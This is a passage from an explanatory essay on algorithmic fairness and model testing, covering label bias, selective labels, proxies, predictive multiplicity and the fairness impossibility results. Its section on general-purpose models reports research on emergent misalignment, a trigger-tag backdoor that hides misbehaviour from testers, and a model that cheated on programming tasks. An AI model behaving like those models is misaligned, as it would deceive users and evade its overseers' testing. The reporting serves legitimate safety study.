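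Adding features can make a bad label more harmful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose the neighbourhood itself has little effect on whether people commit crimes. The person living there has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences. But the heavier policing also makes that person more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as a feature will therefore give the higher score to the person who is probably less likely to offend.

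Leaving a feature out can make a model better at predicting the outcome that really matters. Roughly, this provably happens when, among people who are alike in all their other features, the extra feature goes up with the label but down with the real outcome, or the reverse. A developer can calculate the feature's relationship to the label from the data, but usually has to make an assumption about its relationship to the real outcome, because a developer with records of that outcome could have used them as the label.

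The health data allowed a rare test of the idea because they recorded both cost and health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. For crime, they had 25,918 felony cases but no record of who had actually reoffended, so they simulated reoffending. Which model did better depended on their assumptions about neighbourhoods and crime.

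### Outcomes that earlier decisions hid

Even a well-chosen label may exist for only some people. A bank, for example, has no repayment records for applicants it refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. The model's predictions were easy to check when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers made, but impossible to check when it would have approved a loan they refused, because there was no repayment to observe.

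Suppose a bank lent to 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of those borrowers defaulted, a rate of 10%. A new model would approve 500 of the same borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted, and 100 applicants the bank refused. The model's default rate would be 6.7% (40 in 600) if all 100 would have repaid, and 23.3% (140 in 600) if none would have. The bank has no repayment records for the people it refused, so it cannot tell whether the model is better than its loan officers, however many more records it collects in the same way.

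The bank can narrow the range by making an assumption about the people it refused. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assumes a limit on how much the odds of an outcome can differ between people whose outcomes are known and similar people whose outcomes are hidden. Suppose accepted applicants who resemble the 100 refused ones default 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the odds for the refused applicants are between half and twice as high, then between 11% and 33% of them would default. The model's overall default rate would then be between 8.5% and 12.2%. That range still includes the old rate of 10%, and the factor of two has to come from outside the bank's records.

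The alternative is to find out some of the hidden outcomes. To test this, Mansouri took loans whose repayment was known, hid some of the outcomes, and then revealed a selection. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how much they would reduce the uncertainty about large prediction errors, removed a median of 61% of that uncertainty. Revealing a similar share at random removed 16%.

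To learn whether the people it normally refuses would repay, a real bank would have to lend to some of them and accept the losses. The invented city can collect its missing data less expensively by investigating a random sample of applications that looked fine, though this imposes an investigation on people nobody suspects.

In some settings nobody could run such an experiment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers patients who have had a cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. A model trained on those deaths as ordinary outcomes will learn to repeat the doctors' predictions, even where they were wrong.

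Selective labels can also hide unfairness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that comparing accepted people doesn't reveal disparities among those rejected. For example, a bank's borrowers might default at the same rate in every group even though the bank turns away many reliable applicants from one group.

### Why deleting a protected characteristic is not enough

Developers often respond to worries about discrimination by deleting race, sex or ethnicity from the features. But other features can together act as proxies for the missing one, even if each is only a weak clue. If two groups are the same size and a yes-or-no feature is true for 60% of one and 40% of the other, someone who guesses a person's group from that feature will be right 60% of the time. With 25 such features, a guess based on the majority of the answers is right about 85% of the time, and with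 101, about 98%, provided the features are independent of one another within each group. Real features are less independent than this, but a model may have hundreds of them.

This happened in the child-welfare system. Its developers had excluded indigenous status, but the model still predicted higher risk for indigenous children. It also predicted higher risk for children whose parents had less education or who lived in poorer municipalities. The health algorithm excluded race too, but its main problem was the label.

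A developer can look for proxies by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the remaining features. If it succeeds, those features still contain information about the characteristic. Deciding which of them to delete is harder. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of parole decisions. A developer who removes ethnicity will probably keep the number of past offences, but that number partly reflects how police have treated different ethnic groups. Deleting everything connected to ethnicity could leave almost nothing to predict with. Adding features does not help, because they usually bring more clues to ethnicity.

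Deleting the characteristic from the files also makes it impossible to check the results by group. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore recommended that the government record indigenous and migrant status but use it only for evaluation. The model would never receive this information, but testers could use it to compare the model's errors between groups.

The law can make it difficult to use the data needed to check for bias. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created a narrow exception for developers of high-risk systems who cannot detect and correct bias with other data. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits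 lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion or sex. The main exception is mortgage lending, where lenders have to ask.

These rules sensibly guard against officials looking up people's ethnicity and using it against them, but they can leave a deployer unable to find out whether its model discriminates. Outside auditors often lack the same data. Some organisations estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors. A voluntary survey is more direct, but the people with most reason to distrust the government may be the least likely to answer. If only 60 members of a group reply, the city again has a range of 2% to 18%, and those 60 may not be typical of the group.

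## Testing a model's behaviour before release

Once the invented city has checked its data and trained a model, it tests the model on held-out cases, which are applications it kept out of the training. If the model gets 90% of them right, it will probably get about 90% of future applications right too, as long as they resemble the old ones. But this figure is an average, so the city cannot tell from it how the model will treat an unusual applicant. It also cannot tell what will happen when different people start applying.

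### Features that matter only in combination

Suppose a recent change of address has no effect on the model's score by itself, and neither does a new bank account, but the two together raise it from 0.1 to 0.7. Statisticians call this an interaction. A tester who changes one feature of an ordinary application at a time will miss it, yet the model will flag people who have just moved and switched banks.

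Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 combinations, so a test on 10,000 applications covers less than 1% of them. A computer could quickly score an invented application for every combination, but nobody would know what most of those scores should be. The city could instead check every pair of features. The 190 pairs have four settings each, so this would take 760 checks, and it would reveal the problem with new addresses and new bank accounts. It would miss a jump that requires five features at once, and checking every group of five would take almost 500,000 checks.

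Explanation methods help with individual cases. A popular one uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a baseline applicant, adds the real applicant's features in every possible order, and credits each feature with its average effect on the score. In the example, whichever feature comes second adds the full 0.6, so each gets credit for 0.3. But a linear model that adds 0.3 for each feature would produce the same explanation for an applicant who has both.

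| Applicant | Score from the model with the interaction | Score from the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New address only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| New bank account only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The explanation is correct for that applicant, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who had only moved house. Some versions of the method also report the effects of pairs of inputs, but there are soon too many larger groups to list.

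A non-linear model can be less fair than a linear one by some measures and fairer by others. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* compared a linear and a non-linear model that predicted prolonged opioid use. The non-linear model had larger gaps by gender and obesity, but smaller ones by ethnicity and depression. A developer therefore has to measure the gaps for each model instead of assuming that the simpler one is fairer.

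Errors can also be concentrated among people who share several characteristics, which is a reason to search through subgroups. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for this, cites a 2021 study of models for reading chest X-rays. The models had an overall AUC above 0.90 but missed disease most often in patients who belonged to several minority groups at once. Those groups had been too small to influence training much. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) warns that a model can look fair when testers compare racial groups but still show disparities when they divide patients another way.

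Testing many subgroups for unfair treatment produces false alarms. Five yes-or-no characteristics define 242 subgroups, counting every combination of one or more of them. If a tester uses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, about 12 of those subgroups will appear to be treated unfairly even if the model treats them all equally. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real gaps, especially in small groups.

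### Why the same training can produce different models

The untested combinations matter more because training doesn't always produce the same model. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of the adjustable numbers, and a number called the random seed determines them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how much these choices can matter. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out cases.

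An underspecified training procedure can produce models with the same held-out score, only some of which have a particular flaw. An ordinary flaw in the data, by contrast, affects every model in much the same way. For example, one skin-cancer model relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining it on the same photographs would not have helped, because the ink predicted the label in them.

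D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by retraining models with new random seeds and putting them through stress tests. A stress test might compare a model's accuracy between groups, run the model under new conditions, or change a detail that should not affect the output and check whether it does.

In one experiment, researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the seed for the final stage of training. They then tested the models on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The models' AUCs varied more on these photographs than on the standard test. Two models whose probabilities were similarly reliable for every familiar camera behaved quite differently on the new one. The new test had only 287 images, but the researchers calculated that this was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

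The results for skin conditions were less clear. Across ten retrained models, accuracy varied more for some skin types than it did overall, but chance could explain most of this extra variation. The exception was one medium-brown skin type, and the researchers called even that result exploratory.

They also trained 100 versions of an early language model, BERT, to judge how similar two sentences were. The versions were about equally good at this, but differed greatly in how they treated sentences about men, women and jobs. The correlation between how strongly a version associated a job with women and the share of women in that job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A version's accuracy was only weakly related to how much it relied on these stereotypes, so a developer who had tested for them could have chosen a version that relied on them less, with little loss of accuracy.

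All of these models are old, and more capable ones disagree less. In 2020, pairs of versions of a small image model disagreed on 51% of photographs collected in an unfamiliar way, compared with 25% for a larger model. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) also found that larger medical models disagreed less, and attributed this to their better accuracy. But it found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance still gave conflicting predictions for the same patient.

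Stress tests are therefore still worthwhile, but someone has to think of each one. The researchers tested a new camera because they expected clinics to own different cameras. If the clinics had also photographed patients in darker rooms, the camera test might not have revealed any problem this caused.

### When equally accurate models disagree about a person

Predictive multiplicity is what underspecification means for an individual. Suppose that two models each get 90 of 100 people right. If they make mistakes about the same ten people, they agree about everyone. If they make mistakes about different people, they disagree about 20. For yes-or-no decisions, the general formula is:

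share on whom they disagree = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates, and b is the share of people both models get wrong. If the errors are independent, b is 1% and the models disagree on 18% of people.

For someone in that 18%, the decision depends on which model the developer happened to keep. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reviews earlier findings that these disagreements are most common near the threshold and fall disproportionately on minority groups. A bank that refuses one of these people a loan can truthfully say its model is as accurate as any other, but it will struggle to explain why it did not use the one that would have approved it.

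*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conflict ratio to measure how much similarly accurate models disagree about a person. The developer trains many models, keeps those that are nearly as accurate as the best one, and counts how many decide each way. The conflict ratio is the smaller count divided by the total. If 150 of 200 models flag an applicant and 50 do not, the ratio is 50/200, or 0.25. The highest possible ratio is 0.5, when the models are evenly split.

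How much disagreement a developer finds by retraining a model depends on what they vary. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which no model could do better than a coin toss on half of the cases. They trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 cases, varying the seed and other settings, and the models mostly agreed even about the coin-toss cases. They then trained just 200 models on different random samples of those 8,000 cases and found far more disagreement. A developer who changes only the seed may therefore tell people that the decisions about them are more certain than they are.

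The experiments also counted models as comparable if their accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best, which is a wide margin. When the best model is 78% accurate, a bank could reasonably refuse to use one that is 68% accurate. The experiments would probably have found less conflict with a narrower margin.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the conflict ratio would help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of a high-risk system's accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". Because of the "or", a developer could argue that figures for each group are enough. The ratio would be useful to a deployer even without a legal duty. It can be calculated without knowing the true outcome, so a caseworker could see it for a new applicant and take more care when it was high.

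A low ratio does not mean the decision is right. If the label is wrong, all the models may make the same mistake. For example, every model trained to predict the hospital's costs could have underestimated how sick the same Black patients were.

### Choosing a less discriminatory model

Multiplicity also lets developers choose, from many equally accurate models, one that treats groups more equally. This choice matters in US disparate impact cases, which *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes in three steps. First, a rejected applicant shows that a lender approves one group less often than another. The lender then replies that its model serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

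It is usually mathematically possible to narrow a gap in approval rates between groups without making a model less accurate. Suppose two groups of 500 people apply for loans, and 300 people in one group and 200 in the other would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, leaving a gap of 20 percentage points. Removing the gap means wrongly refusing or approving 100 people in total, which reduces accuracy to 90%. So if the lender's model is less than 90% accurate, some other set of decisions would be just as accurate and have no gap. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but it does not guarantee that anyone can find a usable model that makes those decisions, since nobody knows in advance who will repay.

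The simplest way to search for a less discriminatory model is to retrain the model many times. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) did this about four million times in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, using public data on income, employment and mortgages. For a given dataset and training method, the gap in selection rates between groups was often about 20 percentage points larger in the worst model than in the best, while accuracy usually differed by less than five points. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the smallest gap found by only hundredths of a percentage point on average.

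They also offer a rule for when to stop training more models. Suppose that training another model costs $10 and the company values a one-point reduction in the gap at $1,000. The company should stop when it expects the next model to reduce the gap by less than 0.01 points. Nobody knows that expected reduction exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. A company could show the calculation to a court as evidence that it had searched properly.

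The 20-point spread overstates what a company would gain, because it compares the best of thousands of models with the worst. Laufer and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They trained 100 models, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of cases, and measured it on another. On a large income dataset, the chosen model's gap was about 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average for the 100 models. Accuracy improved with one training method and fell with another. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, they found no reliable improvement. Commercial lenders train on far more data than either study did, and Hays and colleagues expect the lenders' models to vary less.

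A good score on past cases does not prove that an alternative is better. Laufer and colleagues imagine a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old data and every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap in approval rates between groups of new applicants, but no lender could use it. A court usually lacks fresh cases on which to test an alternative, so it has to judge whether the alternative is reasonable, for instance by asking whether it is much more complicated than the original.

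*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a 2024 paper, argues that companies should have to search for a less discriminatory model before they use one for jobs, housing or credit, because a company can hardly call a model necessary if an equally accurate one would do less harm. That seems right when retraining is cheap, and Hays and colleagues spent far less than a cent on each model.

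In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had recently encouraged lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives, issued a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulation on equal credit. According to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, the rule ends the requirement to use such an alternative but still lets applicants sue over deliberate discrimination, including the use of proxies. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

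Lenders still have some legal reasons to search, because the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact have not changed (KPMG, 2026). A court may also strike down the credit rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit against it on 29 October, brought by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers.

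### Whether fairness carries over to new places and times

A developer who has found a fairer model must also consider whether it will stay fair. In a town with a lower base rate, the invented city's model had the same false positive rate but a much higher false discovery rate. Likewise, if the base rate in one district changes over time, an unchanged model can stay fair by one measure and become unfair by another.

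*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that measures of fairness divide in this way when base rates change within groups. The proof assumes that the mix of features stays the same among people who have the outcome and among those who do not. That may be reasonable for the symptoms of a disease, but it is less so for benefit claims, because a new rule or an economic crisis can change who applies as well as how many applications need investigating.

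Tests in new places have produced mixed results. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models to predict income using data from 80,000 Californians, then tested them in 11 other states. With two existing methods for limiting the gap in error rates, the gap exceeded the target in all 11. The paper's own method came closest to the target, but it used data from three further states to adjust its settings, which a developer with data from only one place would not have.

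Some of these failures may come from small samples rather than from any real change. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) repeatedly drew 1,000 records from a home-equity credit dataset, trained a model each time, and compared its measured fairness with its fairness on the full dataset. The measurements varied widely between draws. The paper proposes reporting the worst fairness that would occur in any population close to the sample. This is a useful safeguard, but the developer has to decide how large a difference from the sample to allow for, and the population of the next city may differ by more than that.

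The longest record comes from US veterans' hospitals. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes models trained on surgical cases from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days. Researchers checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, using 1,739,666 cases in all. The gaps between racial groups and between the sexes changed over time. Updating the models on newer data sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gaps, so developers have to test an updated model for fairness again, even if it has become more accurate.

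Before release, a developer can simulate these changes by keeping a whole district or the most recent year of data out of training and testing the model on that, instead of on a random sample. This shows whether the model would have worked under changes that have already happened. The bias in Amsterdam's model reversed direction between the tests on old files and the live pilot, which shows the limits of such testing.

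### Models with no fixed use

All of these tests depend on the developer knowing what the model will be used for. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, does not know this, because customers may use the same model to write letters, screen job applicants or answer medical questions. They may also fine-tune it, training it further on a small set of their own examples.

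In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors showed that fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

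When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same replies produced almost no misalignment. The insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, which seems to have depended on the replies deceiving the user.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular tag appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the tag was present, but less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. A tester who did not know about the tag could have asked thousands of questions and concluded that the model was safe.

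Edward Turner and co-authors soon produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports. As many as 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion adjustable numbers. Researchers at OpenAI identified a pattern of internal activity that helped predict which models would become misaligned, and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent, using tools over many steps.

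These were deliberate experiments, and most companies do not train their models on thousands of deceptive replies. But a company could easily fine-tune a model on customer-service records without noticing that they contain bad advice. Companies should therefore repeat broad tests of behaviour after fine-tuning, including tests on unrelated subjects and on any tasks the model will carry out as an agent. Good results make a problem less likely but cannot rule one out, as the experiment with the tag shows.

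Testing an agent takes many trials, because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, looked for a better way to allocate a small number of trials. They used records of a GPT-4o agent handling 70 airline scenarios, such as changing a flight. They weighted each scenario from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an irreversible action. Their method favoured scenarios with high weights in which the agent seemed likely to fail. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, compared with 25% when they divided the trials evenly.

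Most of this gain did not need complicated statistics. A simple rule, which multiplied each scenario's weight by its observed failure rate, reached 82%. But all of these methods choose only among scenarios that someone has already written, and the researchers set the rule for rating how serious each failure was.

### Which social effects developers test

Developers choose what to test, and some effects get much less attention than others. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing general-purpose models, and 248 later sources, most by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored the detail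 on each from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for results explained well enough to interpret.

Developers' evaluations scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' scored 2.64. Part of the difference probably arises because the researchers searched specifically for outside studies of these subjects and accepted only peer-reviewed papers, but gave a developer's report 0 on any subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not the quality of the test.

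Developers and outsiders both gave the most attention to sensitive content. Only about 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders rarely covered them either. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and reporting on bias also declined. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

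The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for developers, and their answers suggest that the gaps are partly deliberate. One said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies avoided reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad. A third said that no good tests existed for some subjects and that designing new ones took a long time.

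Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it produces stereotypes, but only the developer knows how much electricity training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Outsiders also concentrate on the most popular models, so less popular ones get little scrutiny.

Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of power because these depend on how people use a model. A developer could therefore get the top score on all seven subjects without examining any of those effects.

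## Choosing and checking a measure of fairness

Anyone testing a model for unfairness between groups has to decide which numbers to compare. The invented city's model had the same false positive rate in two places but very different false discovery rates, because the base rates differed. Better engineering usually can't remove such conflicts, so the city has to choose a measure and justify that choice.

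### Equal selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of each group that a model selects, flags or approves. Equal selection rates, also known as statistical parity or demographic parity, mean that:

P(selected | group 1) = P(selected | group 2)

The vertical bar means "among people in". An employer can check whether the selection rates are equal on the day it makes its decisions, because it doesn't have to know who would have done the job well. But ignoring that information is also a weakness. As in the earlier loan example, even a perfect model selects groups at different rates when their base rates differ, so it would fail this check. An employer could also pass the check by choosing carefully among the men and picking the same proportion of women at random.

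The best-known test of selection rates is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. They calculated an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's audits of hiring software use the same ratio.

Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or exactly 0.8, so the employer just passes. A significance test checks whether chance could easily have produced the gap:

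z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and s is the selection rate for both groups combined. So z is 0.10/0.070, or about 1.4. The usual threshold is 1.96, which chance alone would exceed, in either direction, only 5% of the time. A gap of ten percentage points between two groups of 100 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

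The ratio and the test can lead to different conclusions. If the employer had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the employer would have failed the four-fifths rule, but z would have been only 1.6. A large employer that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.9, although z is 7.1 and chance is not a plausible explanation. A careful employer reports both, because the ratio measures the size of the gap and the test measures the strength of the evidence that the gap is not due to chance.

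The result also depends on whether the employer counts acceptances or rejections. An employer that rejects 2% of men and 10% of women has an impact ratio of 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, and passes easily, even though it rejects women five times as often.

### Equal errors and equal meaning

The other group measures compare predictions with actual outcomes, so they require outcome data. Each uses the confusion matrix, which counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN).

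| Measure to equalise | Formula within each group | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP/(FP + TN) | The risk of a wrongful flag for someone without the outcome |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN/(FN + TP) | The chance that the model misses a true case |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP/(FP + TP) | How often a flag is wrong |
| False positive share | FP/everyone | How much wrongful flagging the whole group bears |

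A model has balanced error rates, or satisfies equalized odds, if its false positive rates and false negative rates are both equal across groups. It satisfies predictive parity if its false discovery rates are equal across groups. These terms are easy to confuse. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the false positive rate with the formula for the false discovery rate. Readers of a fairness report should therefore check the denominator of each rate.

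Calibration is the counterpart of predictive parity for scores. A score is calibrated between groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to:

P(outcome | score = r, group 1) = P(outcome | score = r, group 2)

A stricter version also requires that share to equal the score, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome.

Calibrated scores do not guarantee equal false discovery rates. Suppose a model gives 80 people in one group a score of 0.9 and 20 people a score of 0.6, while in another group it gives 20 people a 0.9 and 80 people a 0.6. The city flags everyone above 0.5. If the scores are accurate, 16 of the 100 flags in the first group are wrong, compared with 34 of the 100 in the second. The second group has more wrong flags because it has more borderline cases, even though a given score means the same thing in both groups.

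### Fairness between individuals

A model can satisfy a group measure and still treat individuals badly. If the city's model had a lower false positive rate for Dutch applicants than for others, the city could close the gap by investigating some blameless Dutch applicants at random.

Individual fairness is meant to rule this out. Cynthia Dwork and co-authors proposed that a model should treat similar people similarly, which can be written as a limit on how far two people's scores may differ:

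|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

Here r(x) and r(x′) are the two scores, and d measures how different the two people are in ways that matter to the decision. Someone has to choose d, which is difficult because the mathematics doesn't determine how much a given difference matters. For example, an applicant who has had two addresses in a year and another who has had four might be nearly identical or quite different.

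Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and co-authors proposed in 2017, compares a person with an imagined version of the same person. A model is counterfactually fair to an applicant if the score would have been the same had the applicant belonged to a different group:

r(x) = r(x*)

Here x* stands for the features the applicant would have had if born with a different nationality. Changing only the nationality in the file is not enough, because the applicant might also have had a different job, address and savings. The developer needs a causal model of how nationality affects all of these, and cannot confirm from the files alone that the model is right.

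Some philosophers doubt that the question always makes sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be male in our society. If so, nobody can change only a person's sex and hold everything else about them fixed. Weinberger replies that the causal approach still works if it focuses on signals of sex or race, such as a name on an application.

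### How the measures are tied together

The conflict between group measures follows from a short calculation. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, and write TPR for the share of true cases that the model catches, which is 1 − FNR. The model then produces:

TP = TPR × p × N

FP = FPR × (1 − p) × N

Dividing the second line by the first removes N:

FP/TP = (FPR/TPR) × (1 − p)/p

The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is also FDR/(1 − FDR). Putting the two expressions together and rearranging gives:

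FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

In the invented city, p is 0.1, FDR is 90/160 and TPR is 0.7. The three factors are 0.111, 1.286 and 0.7. Their product is 0.1, which matches the false positive rate in the original table.

This is an identity, so it holds for every model and every human decision-maker. If two groups have different base rates but the same FDR and TPR, the first factor on the right differs between the groups and the other two do not, so the false positive rates must also differ.

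### The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility results

This calculation mattered because of an argument about COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica analysed the tool's scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as low-risk about half as often as white defendants.

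Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides were factually correct. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and its false discovery rates were similar for the two groups at thresholds of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale, but its error rates differed between them at every threshold.

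The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor in the identity is 0.51/0.49, or 1.04, for Black defendants and 0.39/0.61, or 0.64, for white defendants. Even if COMPAS had had equal false discovery rates and had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, its false positive rate would have been 63% higher for Black defendants. It also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which widened the gap.

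Chouldechova concluded from the identity that if two groups have different base rates and a model has the same false discovery rate in both, its false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. A model that never flags anyone wrongly is an exception, because its false discovery rate and false positive rate are zero in every group. This holds even if the model misses some true cases, although people often say that only a perfect model is an exception.

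Around the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in each group with a given score, the share who have the outcome equals the score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
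- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a set of scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, so:

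p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This rearranges to:

(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

If the balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in both groups. Only one value of p then satisfies the equation, so the base rates must be equal, unless prediction is perfect (y is 1 and x is 0). For example, if the base rates are 10% and 20% and people with the outcome have an average score of 0.6 in both groups, people without the outcome will average about 0.04 in the first group and 0.10 in the second.

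Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold together only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. When base rates differ only slightly, the conflict can therefore be small. With base rates of 10% and 11%, and a false discovery rate of 50% and a TPR of 70% in both groups, the false positive rates are 7.8% and 8.7%, a difference that may be too small to matter. A deployer should calculate the size of the conflict before treating it as a dilemma.

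A model can meet every condition and still be no good. When base rates are equal, for example, it can meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions by giving everyone the same score. A deployer who cares only about error rates can equalise them, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, as long as they give up calibration or equal false discovery rates.

### Whether unequal numbers are unfair

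The impossibility results amount to a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all of these measures to be equal. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that it doesn't. He lists eleven measures from the literature and describes an imaginary predictor that is obviously fair but violates ten of them.

Each person in his example gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, regardless of the room. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in exactly the labelled proportions, the results are as follows.

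| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% |

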